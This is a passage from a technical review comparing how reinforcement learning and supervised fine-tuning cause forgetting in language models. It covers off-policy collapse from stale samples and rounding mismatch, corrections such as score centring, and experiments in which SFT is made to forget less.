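Images alone can't explain the heavy losses on MRCL, since three of the five sequences in *Beyond Forgetting* also used images. Two other differences could matter more. Each sequence in *Beyond Forgetting* drew on a single category of puzzle, while MRCL moves from medical images to mazes, geometry, jigsaws and financial charts. Training in *Beyond Forgetting* was also much shorter, with 500 steps shared across all the tasks in a sequence (50 per task for the ten algorithmic tasks), compared with 300 to 600 steps per task on MRCL. Either difference could reduce forgetting, but no experiment separates their effects.

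Tasks that have little in common don't always interfere under RL. *TSRL* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested text-only agents, which complete tasks over many steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on either ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, or WebShop, where the agent has to buy a suitable product online, and then on the other. The table gives success rates (%) before and after training on the second task.

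| Order | Method | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, then WebShop | SFT | 74.4 → 69.3 | 2.8 → 18.3 |
| ALFWorld, then WebShop | GRPO | 74.4 → 74.2 | 2.8 → 70.0 |
| WebShop, then ALFWorld | SFT | 64.3 → 29.4 | 24.2 → 64.2 |
| WebShop, then ALFWorld | GRPO | 64.3 → 65.0 | 24.2 → 78.0 |

GRPO learned far more than SFT whichever task came first, and it forgot essentially nothing. SFT lost 5 points in one order and 35 in the other. GRPO's result is a clear counterexample to any general claim that RL on successive tasks causes severe forgetting, though it covers only two tasks. The heaviest losses on MRCL accumulated over several stages, but SFT's 35-point fall on Navigation happened in one.

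Model size doesn't explain the difference either. On MRCL, GRPO lost about half as much as SFT at all three sizes. The amount GRPO lost shrank slightly as the models grew, which may be because the 8-billion-parameter models trained for fewer steps on four of the five tasks. Fu, Jiang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to search the web and tested its mathematics. Its average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME was 15.0% before training, 15.0% after RL and 10.7% after SFT. The two competitions have only 60 problems in total, so this is weak evidence that RL keeps its advantage in larger models.

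The biggest gap in the MRCL evidence is the effect of task order. Navigation came second, so three later tasks could damage it, while only one task came after the jigsaws. Putting Navigation last would have removed the largest single source of forgetting from the final average for every method. Geometry harmed Navigation more under RL and jigsaws harmed it more under SFT, so another order could also have changed the difference between RL and SFT.

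### When SFT and RL follow each other

Developers commonly train a model with SFT first and RL second. This order would work poorly if RL erased what SFT had taught. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) argues that the opposite order is the dangerous one, because SFT changes the weights much more than RL does and can overwrite what RL taught.

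They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each method at the same learning rate and on the same amount of data. SFT moved the weights much further in every layer. They then undid a random half of each model's weight changes. Average accuracy fell from 35.5% to 29.9% for the RL model, but only from 29.3% to 28.4% for the SFT model. Apparently, most of RL's changes were needed, while many of SFT's were redundant. They accept that RL could be the method that overwrites if its updates were larger than SFT's.

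They say that RL causes almost no forgetting of what SFT taught, but they did not test this directly. Their benchmark table offers some indirect evidence, since it compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL, both on mathematics.

| Measure | 1.5B: SFT | 1.5B: SFT, then RL | 7B: SFT | 7B: SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on six tests (%) | 32.6 | 33.5 | 48.9 | 49.3 |
| AIME 2025 (%) | 13.0 | 9.2 | 23.1 | 19.6 |
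| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge and reasoning (%) | 23.5 | 29.0 | 48.6 | 49.6 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 13,403 | 12,601 | 10,166 | 10,832 |

The averages held up, and although accuracy fell on the 2025 AIME at both sizes, each drop amounts to only about one problem out of 30. The answer lengths are more informative. Models trained with RL alone wrote 913 and 653 tokens on average, so RL after SFT had left SFT's long reasoning style almost unchanged. But both stages taught mathematics, so these results can't show whether RL on mathematics would erase an unrelated skill learned through SFT. The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues' released models, whose instruction following hardly changed when RL followed SFT.

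RL may even undo some of the damage from SFT. In the agent experiments, the WebShop model's success rate fell from 64.3% to 29.4% after SFT on ALFWorld, but it was 58.7% after SFT followed by GRPO. The GRPO stage used only ALFWorld, so if both runs used the same SFT stage, the model regained most of its shopping ability without further training on WebShop.

For the opposite order, Yuan and colleagues alternated RL and SFT throughout training and froze the weights that RL had changed most whenever they switched to SFT. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 34.0% to 38.4%. The improvement fits their view that SFT overwrites what RL teaches, but freezing also limits how far SFT can move the model, which could reduce overfitting.

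## High learning rates, stale samples and missing penalties

Both founding studies trace RL's low forgetting to on-policy data, meaning answers the model has just written. Large RL systems often train on answers that are not strictly on-policy, because they come from an older version of the model or from software that computes slightly different probabilities than the training software. In 2026 several groups showed that either problem can make an RL run collapse, with accuracy on the target task falling far below its peak and sometimes to zero. Such a collapse may damage the model's other abilities as much as SFT does, but few researchers have checked.

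### How RL becomes off-policy

An RL system usually runs two programs on copies of the same weights. The sampler writes the answers, and the trainer calculates the updates. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, list three ways in which the answers stop matching the model under training:

- Generation and training overlap. Answers vary greatly in length, and a system that waits for the longest one leaves processors idle. Many developers therefore let the sampler keep writing while the trainer works, so the trainer learns from answers that an earlier version of the model wrote.
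- Several updates share one batch of answers. Only the first of them uses fresh answers.
- The two programs round numbers differently. Many developers run the sampler at lower precision to save time, and rounding makes even the order of addition matter. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from a 4-bit number format, in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 comes to 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) comes to 2.

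Overlap and reuse make answers stale. Staleness is the number of updates the trainer has made since the sampler last received new weights. Rounding affects even fresh answers. Its average effect on a token's probability is small, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the largest gap in a batch can approach 1.0 in log-probability, so one program gives a token almost three times the probability the other does.

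### Why a mismatch biases the update

Let p be the trainer's probability for a token and q the sampler's. To make a token more probable, the trainer moves the weights in the direction ∇log p(token), which statisticians call the score. Marek and Ryabinin split the average update at any point in an answer into two parts, with all averages taken over the tokens that the sampler draws:

average update = (average reward × average score) + covariance(reward, score)

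The covariance shows which tokens led to higher rewards, so it is the part worth learning from. The product before it, called drift, doesn't depend on which token received which reward. When p and q are equal, the average score is zero, so drift disappears.

Suppose the trainer gives two tokens, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each, while the sampler gives A 0.6. Every answer earns a reward of 1, so neither token is better. Drawing A pushes A's raw score up by 0.5, and drawing B pushes A's score down by 0.5. The average push is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, or +0.1, so training makes A more probable only because the sampler gave it a higher probability than the trainer did.

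If the sampler were fixed, this would stop once the trainer also gave A a probability of 0.6. But the sampler regularly copies the trainer's new weights, and its rounding error again raises A's probability above the trainer's, so the trainer's probability keeps rising too. Marek and Ryabinin use this loop to explain why SFT, whose teacher stays fixed, can learn steadily from an entirely different model's answers while RL can fail because of rounding errors.

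Importance weights remove the bias by multiplying each token's update by p/q. In the example, they multiply A's updates by 0.83 and B's by 1.25, which returns the average push to zero. But they also add noise. A token with p = 0.01 and q = 0.0001 gets a weight of 100 and can dominate a batch, so developers cap the weights, often at 2, which brings back some of the bias.

GRPO's clipping uses a similar ratio, but only to limit the size of the change, and does not correct the average. Comparing answers within a group doesn't remove drift either. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but the expected advantage is positive partway through a promising solution and negative after a mistake.

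Marek and Ryabinin's correction, score centring, subtracts the sampler's average score from each update. In the example, it would subtract 0.1 from every push on A.

### Staleness multiplied by learning rate

A stale answer does more harm when each update is larger, because the trainer has moved further from the model that generated it. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* by training Llama 3.2 assistants of 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 MATH problems. They used ordinary GRPO and refreshed the sampler every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Both sizes gave the same results. The table shows how many updates the models completed before collapsing.

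| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the refresh interval and the learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. In further runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, the boundary was between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the interval therefore roughly halves the highest safe learning rate.

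How soon a run collapsed depended only on the learning rate. In all nine combinations that collapsed, the number of updates completed times the learning rate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A lower rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it, and a developer who stops watching after 200 good updates may miss a collapse at 320. Four runs with a refresh every 32 updates and rates between 0.5 and 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ went about 1,400 updates without collapsing, more than twice as long as they would have lasted under this pattern.

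Going by the product, more frequent refreshes can offset a higher learning rate. Refreshing every 8 updates at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ gives the same product as refreshing every 2 updates at 4 × 10⁻⁶. Both lie beyond the boundary, but by the timing rule the first run would last 32 updates and the second only 8. The equivalence is also approximate, because the important quantity in Song, Xu and colleagues' theory is the average staleness, which is 3.5 updates for an interval of 8 and 0.5 for an interval of 2. The shorter interval is therefore less risky than the product implies. Song, Xu and colleagues did not test a rate as high as 4 × 10⁻⁶.

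The exact agreement in the table partly reflects coarse measurement. A collapse could be detected only when the sampler received new weights, so a time of 32 updates with an interval of 32 means that the collapse came sometime in the first 32. Most combinations were also run only once, though two more runs of the larger model with an interval of 32 gave the same times. With its sampler refreshed every 16 updates, Qwen3-8B collapsed at the same learning rates as the Llama models but took twice as many updates to do so.

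### Collapse from rounding alone

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* isolated the effect of rounding with VeXact, a sampler built to give exactly the same probabilities as the trainer. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with REINFORCE, using each batch of answers only once so that none was stale. With vLLM, a widely used sampler, the reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280, whereas it reached 0.534 with VeXact.

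Clipping didn't prevent the problem. In GRPO runs on Qwen3-1.7B, the training reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it fell to about 0.4 when the clipping ratio used the sampler's recorded probabilities. When the trainer recalculated those probabilities itself, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero. Recalculation hides the mismatch because the ratio starts at 1 no matter how much the trainer's probabilities differ from the sampler's. Estimates of the KL divergence between successive versions of the model also looked normal during the first 700 steps, so monitoring them would not have revealed the problem.

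Marek and Ryabinin found that a more severe mismatch did more damage to training. They trained the base version of the same 30-billion-parameter model for 800 steps and lowered the sampler's precision in stages. With 8-bit numbers, plain RL trained steadily to 58% accuracy on the training problems. When the sampler also stored its working memory in 4 bits, plain RL collapsed within 200 steps, while capped importance weights reached 51% and score centring 52%. In the harshest setting, score centring reached 30%, capped weights 12%, and every other method less than 5%. They made the mismatch unusually severe so that failures would appear quickly. They argue that a milder mismatch would cause the same failures in longer runs, which they couldn't afford to test.

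### Corrections for stale answers

The best correction depends on the source of the mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps, with either an 8-bit sampler or one that kept the starting weights throughout. The table gives accuracy on problems outside the training set, calculated from 512 answers per model and averaged over three runs.

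| Training | 8-bit sampler (%) | Stale sampler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| RL with fresh answers and a matching sampler | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| RL without correction | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Capped importance weights | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Capped weights and score centring | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Rounding error stays about the same size throughout training, so subtracting it works. Staleness grows with each update, and any bias that the correction leaves behind makes the next update worse. Importance weights fail in turn once a few tokens carry most of the weight. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, given here as a share of the n tokens:

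effective share = (Σw)² / (n · Σw²)

If nine tokens have a weight of 0.1 and one has a weight of 9, the effective sample size is a 0.12 share of the actual one, so the ten tokens count for little more than one. On Qwen3-1.7B, importance weighting began to go wrong at step 11, when this share fell below one half. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore refresh the sampler whenever the share falls below one half, which prevented collapses that clipping alone had not.

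Stale answers can stay useful for far longer than these experiments suggest. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) made 1,024 updates from each batch of answers, so a run of 4,096 updates needed only four batches. With the usual clipping band of 0.8 to 1.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned steadily but levelled off early, because a growing share of the stale tokens fell outside the band. A band of 0 to 5 let it learn much more before it collapsed.

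They traced the collapse to answers with negative advantages. RL keeps pushing down the probability of the same wrong answers, until the current model would almost never write some of their early tokens. GRPO weights each later token by its own ratio and does not account for how unlikely the model is to reach that point, so it keeps making large updates for contexts the model almost never reaches. Skipping only the tokens whose ratio had become tiny did not prevent the collapse, but also skipping the rest of the answer after them did.

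μ-GRPO drops a wrong answer entirely once the ratio for any of its tokens becomes tiny. It matched or beat standard GRPO's average accuracy on four of five models and trained 1.53 times as fast on average. This result also limits how far the Llama boundary applies. If that boundary held everywhere, 1,024 updates between refreshes would require a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ or less. The experiments differed in models, data and clipping, so probably no single product of learning rate and updates between refreshes is safe for all RL systems.

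### Prior abilities in unstable runs

These studies mainly measured the target task. In Li, Zhou and Lan's run with stale samples, Countdown accuracy fell from 8.2% to 0.2%, which shows that a collapse can destroy ability the model had before training. A model that collapses this badly has probably lost other abilities too, but it could also have learned to respond badly to only one kind of prompt. Tests on other subjects would distinguish these possibilities, but none of the collapse studies uses such tests to compare its failed runs with SFT.

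Jin and colleagues come closest to testing another subject. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, making one or four updates from each batch of 2,048 samples, and also tested it on logic puzzles from ZebraLogic. The table gives the best accuracy each run reached.

| Test | One update per batch (%) | Four updates per batch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.7 | 62.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 65.2 | 50.8 |
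| MATH-500 | 96.6 | 96.0 |
| ZebraLogic | 61.2 | 46.3 |

Reusing answers lowered scores on logic as much as on competition mathematics, so the effect wasn't confined to the training subject. But without the starting model's scores, we can't tell whether the four-update run lost logical ability or only gained less. Peak scores also leave out any ability a model lost later in training. The model's design may have made the problem worse. It sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and a small difference in probabilities can send the same token to different ones in the sampler and the trainer.

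*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), which describes an off-policy method for training agents, gives the most direct report of lost prior abilities. Several parts of the method rely on the model following written instructions that it never practises during training. As training went on, the model became worse at following them, and eventually the training score collapsed to zero in every run. The researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and stopped their main experiments before it set in. They inferred the loss from the failure of their own system, and did not test instruction following separately or run SFT for comparison.

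A high learning rate alone seems to do little harm when the model trains on answers it has just written. Chen and colleagues trained their two smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, at a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, 100 times the highest rate in the collapse experiments on Llama. However, they updated the model immediately after it wrote each group of answers. Across the three target tasks, the drop in other abilities ranged from −0.6 to 1.6 points with GRPO and from 6.2 to 29.5 points with SFT at the same learning rate.

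The sweep behind *RL's Razor* also used high learning rates. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their RL models at 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵, with no KL penalty and at most two updates per batch. At the top of that range, the learning rate times two updates per batch is 1 × 10⁻⁴, about 30 times the value at which the Llama models collapsed. Either their setup tolerated much larger updates, or they discarded failed runs when they kept only well-tuned models. The published curves don't show which.

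### Fresh answers or wrong answers

RL differs from SFT in where its training answers come from and in its use of wrong answers. Lai and colleagues had attributed RL's low forgetting to the wrong answers. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four objectives, one for each combination of the two features.

| Objective | Source of the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
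|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | The current model | No | Low, similar to GRPO |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High, similar to SFT |
| SFT | Another model | No | High |

1–0 REINFORCE gives a correct answer a weight of 1 and a wrong one 0, so it amounts to SFT on the correct answers that the model has just written. SimPO learns from pairs of answers, as DPO does, by minimising

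loss = −log σ( log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer) − 1 )

which keeps widening the gap between the two. The researchers chose it because simply pushing down the probability of wrong answers from another model made training unstable.

GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE reached higher accuracy on the chemistry questions while staying closer to the starting model. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from training on answers sampled from the current model, rather than from using wrong answers. The evidence comes from one task and one small model, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test RL on answers from older versions of the model. Large asynchronous systems train on such answers.

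Penalizing wrong answers may still matter for stability. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown with a small, deliberate error in the sampler's weights. When the model kept training on newly sampled answers, rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones were the least stable, and rewards centred within each group, which push down wrong answers, were the most stable. With a fixed set of answers, only rewards of 1 and 0 were stable. Even if a method without penalties forgets as little as GRPO when the sampler's and trainer's weights match, it may therefore be more likely to collapse when they don't.

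### The exception among the Llama models

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of GRPO to see which ones limited forgetting. Removing the KL penalty, which they had set at 0.05, barely changed the gains and drops except in the Llama models trained on IFEval, where it made a clear difference. They don't discuss the cause, but learning to follow formatting instructions may change a model's answers to many other kinds of prompt, so a penalty for drifting from the starting model could prevent more forgetting there than on Countdown.

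REINFORCE, which does not compare responses within a group as GRPO does, had its largest drop on the same task. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's gain and drop in points.

| Target task | GRPO gain | GRPO drop | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | SFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 18.4 | 3.4 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 27.8 |
| MMLU | 14.6 | −0.2 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 38.5 |
| Countdown | 60.4 | −0.5 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 36.4 |

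On IFEval, GRPO and REINFORCE gained almost the same amount, but REINFORCE lost more than twice as much elsewhere. Chen and colleagues conclude that the comparison within a group mainly affects how much a model learns, and that fresh answers account for most of the protection against forgetting. Their MMLU and Countdown results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because REINFORCE also learned much less than GRPO on both tasks and so had less opportunity to cause forgetting.

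Even at its worst, REINFORCE lost about a quarter as much as SFT on IFEval, though SFT also gained 7.4 points more. This exception shows that training on fresh answers doesn't always keep forgetting close to zero, and that the rest of the algorithm can matter. GRPO's penalty checks the model only on the current task, whereas the penalties in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* compare the trained model with the original on the instructions it was forgetting how to follow.

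## Supervised fine-tuning that forgets as little as reinforcement learning

RL becomes more prone to forgetting when it trains on answers that don't come from the current model. SFT can be made less prone to it, because developers choose the answers it trains on, and these don't have to come from a larger model with its own writing style.

### Four sources of answers

Chen and colleagues tried SFT on answers from four sources:

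- Another model: correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as in their main comparison.
- The starting model: five answers to each question, written once before training, with every correct one kept.
- The current model, refreshed: a new set of answers at the start of each pass over the data.
- An RL run: answers that GRPO had sampled during training, saved and reused for SFT.

The table gives the drop on other tasks, in points, for the first two sources and for GRPO, on their two smallest models.

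| Starting model | Target task | SFT, larger model's answers | SFT, starting model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

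Fine-tuning on the starting model's own answers reduced forgetting surprisingly little. The average drop was about 17 points, compared with about 21 for fine-tuning on the larger model's answers and about half a point for GRPO. Using the starting model's own answers instead of the larger model's reduced forgetting for both models on IFEval but increased it for both on MMLU. The starting model's answers became off-policy after the first update.

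Refreshing the answers worked much better. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with IFEval and MMLU as target tasks, and trained until the model matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT. They describe the forgetting as mild or absent. SFT on the saved RL answers gained marginally less than GRPO and forgot slightly more. They show both results only in graphs, so it is hard to tell how large the "mild" loss was.

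Refreshing the answers on every pass means refreshing them only about every 100 updates, given 12,000 to 13,000 questions, one answer per question and batches of 128. Some RL runs on stale samples collapsed even with a refresh every 32 updates. SFT on correct answers may tolerate the longer delay because it never directly lowers an answer's probability. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse of their RL runs to repeated updates that lowered the probability of wrong answers.

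Refreshing the answers at every update would turn this kind of SFT into 1–0 REINFORCE, which forgot about as little as GRPO in Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment. The gap in forgetting between SFT and RL therefore closes partly because the two methods become nearly the same. SFT on refreshed answers still needs an automatic check to discard wrong ones, and the model must solve some problems before it can learn anything. In a small digit-recognition experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also got SFT to retain old abilities by using ideal labels that kept the model close to where it started.

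### Matching the amount of data

RL also trains on more answers than SFT usually does. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, GRPO sampled eight answers to each question, while ordinary SFT trained on one. They trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty, and tested it on twelve tasks outside mathematics, including science questions, planning, commonsense reasoning and exams in Chinese. RL raised the average on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

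The answers for SFT came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the Qwen2.5-7B model that had just been trained with RL. The table gives SFT's average on the twelve tasks.

| Source of the answers | One correct answer per question | About 138,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With one answer per question, the best mixture (70% from the RL-trained model) reached 40.1, well short of RL. Hou and colleagues then ran SFT on as many correct answers to each question as RL had sampled, about 39,600 in total, and it scored slightly below RL. When they added about 98,600 wrong answers, so that SFT used as many answers as RL had, it matched RL.

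Surprisingly, copying wrong answers helps. Hou and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to grade the reasoning in 10,000 wrong answers from each source, and it judged the intermediate steps right or mostly right in 91% of them. With a weaker grader, the figure was 82%. SFT on these answers reinforces the sound steps along with the final mistake. When the researchers replaced about 10,000 of the wrong answers with new correct ones, the average went from 43.7 to 43.4, so the wrong answers were apparently no worse as training material.

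More answers mean more updates, which alone could explain the improvement. To check, the researchers made three passes over the 39,600 correct answers, which took nearly as much computation as one pass over the full set. They also trained on a half, a quarter or an eighth of the full set with proportionally more passes. The models trained on fewer distinct answers did worse in general reasoning, so variety mattered as well as the number of updates.

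The researchers attribute this to the range of solution methods in the data. Qwen3-32B sorted the methods in the answers into 138 types, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction. Of these, 137 appeared at least 100 times in the answers RL sampled, 132 in a set with eight answers per question, and 101 in a set with one. When answers that used rare methods were removed from its training data, the SFT model used those methods 455 times instead of 550 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and reached 40 right answers with them instead of 108. Rare methods in the training data therefore carry over to other subjects, but these counts don't show how much of the twelve-task average depends on them.

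Hou and colleagues also analyse a much simplified network with one attention layer. Each training question has K correct methods, and the SFT data mostly use one of them. On a new question that only one method solves, SFT almost always succeeds if that method made up at least 1/log K of the training answers, but succeeds at most half the time if it made up less than 1/K. For K = 138 those thresholds would be about 20% and 0.7%, although the proof concerns very large K. RL succeeds in both cases, but the analysis assumes that it maximises the exact average reward, so it never has to find a rare method by sampling, as a real RL run does.

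The evidence that SFT can match RL is stronger than the evidence that SFT can beat RL. The 90/10 mixture scored 0.6 points above RL, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of test questions alone. The researchers trained each model once and picked the best of several mixtures using the same tests they used to compare it with RL. When they repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, the 90/10 mixture scored 1.2 points below RL, and the best mixture, now 50/50, scored 0.1 points above it.

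SFT on 138,000 answers from Qwen3-14B still trailed RL by 7 points. It caught up only when the answers came from a model already trained with RL, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment with saved answers. Both results suggest that the benefit of RL lies in the answers it produces, but in both cases a developer still has to run RL first.

### What the average hides

The results differ across the twelve tasks. The table shows six of the tasks for the runs with one answer per question, along with two averages. The average in the last row excludes MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+.

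| Test | Before training | RL | SFT, RL-trained model's answers | SFT, 70/30 mixture | SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 9.2 | 45.7 | 19.4 | 21.3 | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro+ | 21.0 | 31.8 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 0.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 10.9 | 42.9 | 33.8 | 37.3 | 42.1 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 23.3 | 50.1 | 58.0 | 53.4 | 45.3 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 40.1 | 43.6 | 42.4 | 47.8 | 36.5 |
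| PIQA (physical commonsense) | 77.1 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| Average of all twelve | 33.8 | 43.8 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 34.9 |
| Average of the other ten | 37.5 | 44.7 | 43.2 | 44.5 | 41.7 |

SFT on the RL-trained model's answers scored 8 points higher than RL on planning and 26 points lower on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro scores are suspicious because SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%, while guessing among up to ten options would score about 10%. The model most likely gave its answers in a format the grading program could not read. Without the two MMLU-Pro tests, the 70/30 mixture trailed RL by 0.2 points, compared with 3.7 on all twelve tests. So even with one answer per question, most of SFT's shortfall came from the two MMLU-Pro tests, where answer format may have mattered as much as reasoning.

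These experiments test transfer more than forgetting, partly because Qwen2.5-7B scored near chance on MMLU-Pro before training and had little measured ability there to lose. About four-fifths of RL's gain came from MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and ACPBench, where mathematics training taught the model to reason its way to an answer.

Losses on individual tests are a better sign of forgetting. With one answer per question, SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers lowered eight of the twelve scores, while RL lowered three, none by more than a point. SFT on the RL-trained model's answers lowered six, but the largest fall outside MMLU-Pro+ was 1.8 points. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that SFT on answers from RL forgets little. But Hou and colleagues did not test instruction following, conversation or refusals, and they report the general results as averages for the runs with 138,000 answers.

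### When the teacher resembles the student

The gap might also narrow if the teacher already writes and reasons much as the student does. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and the finished assistant Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics, either with GRPO or with SFT on 40,000 solutions by Qwen3-32B. This teacher belongs to the same family as Qwen3-14B-Base. The table gives scores in percent, and its two averages are unweighted.

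| Test | Qwen: before, SFT, RL | Gemma: before, SFT, RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four mathematics tests | 28.8, 55.2, 40.9 | 34.6, 36.9, 36.7 |
| Average of fourteen other tests | 38.2, 22.2, 41.6 | 46.8, 20.7, 47.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4, 56.1, 47.3 | 38.1, 32.8, 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3, 61.8, 66.1 | 69.3, 49.6, 65.0 |
| IFEval | 66.2, 22.0, 59.6 | 69.3, 23.9, 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8, 0.0, 29.1 | 61.2, 0.0, 60.2 |

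After SFT, Gemma scored lower on all fourteen tests outside mathematics. Qwen improved on four of them, including tests of science and planning, and on GPQA it beat the RL model by nearly 9 points.

Cheng and colleagues explain the difference with a theory in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL reinforces every strategy that solves the training problems and keeps the model's own preferences among them, while SFT reinforces only those in the teacher's solutions. Suppose a model uses algebra 60% of the time, geometry 30% and guesswork 10%, and both algebra and geometry solve the training problems. In the theory, RL moves it to two-thirds algebra and one-third geometry. SFT on solutions from a teacher who always uses geometry leaves it with geometry alone, so it fails on a new task that only algebra can solve. If the teacher's strategies suit the new task, SFT improves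 the model on that task.

The RL result depends on a very small KL penalty. Without one, the model in the theory keeps only the valid strategy it used most at the start. This resembles the concentration on one strategy that Huang and colleagues describe.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the match between teacher and student. Cheng and colleagues used one teacher, and the two students differ in more than family, since Gemma had already been trained as an assistant. On the fourteen other tests, Gemma lost 26 points and Qwen lost 16, but they ended within 1.5 points of each other, so Gemma's larger loss mostly reflects its higher starting score. On IFEval, they lost almost the same amount, 45 and 44 points. Testing the explanation would require training each student on solutions from a Qwen teacher and, separately, on solutions from a Gemma teacher.

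Some of these losses may also come from how the SFT models answered. Both scored zero on HaluEval and on a science-knowledge test, and 1.6% on CoQA, which asks questions in conversation. A model that had only become worse would rarely get every question wrong. Cheng and colleagues let the SFT models think at length before answering and cut off answers to the science test at 4,096 tokens, so the models may have run out of tokens or given answers in a form the scoring could not use.

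Even with a well-matched teacher, SFT caused more forgetting than RL. The Gemma results are one of the clearer comparisons because SFT and RL raised mathematics scores by nearly the same amount (2.4 and 2.2 points). On the other tests, SFT lowered scores by 26 points, while RL raised them by about 1.

### How correct examples can cause errors

When Chen and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues used SFT to train models on another model's solutions, they used only correct ones, and the trained models still got worse at other tasks. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a theory of how this can happen. A teacher model's answers reflect its preferences among equally correct wordings, and SFT teaches those preferences along with the content. Because the network uses the same weights for wording and meaning, learning the wording can disturb what the model knows.

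Suppose a solution can open with "Observe" or "So" and be right either way. The model uses each half the time, and the teacher uses "Observe" 90% of the time. The average push on the score of "Observe" is the teacher's frequency minus the model's. It starts at 0.4 and reaches zero only when the model also uses "Observe" 90% of the time. By then the gap between the two words' scores has widened by log 9, or about 2.2.

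Suppose shared weights carry 30% of this change over to an unrelated question, where it favours a wrong answer. The model used to get that question right 80% of the time. The right answer's lead in score falls from 1.39 to 0.73, and the model's accuracy falls to 67%, even though no training example contained an error. If the teacher had used the two words equally often, the average push would have been zero and the model would not have drifted, as the theory predicts.

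This account fits several of the results. Qwen2.5-7B picked up Qwen3-14B's wording when trained on its answers, whereas the RL-trained model wrote much like the student. GRPO largely avoids the problem because the model has no teacher to imitate.

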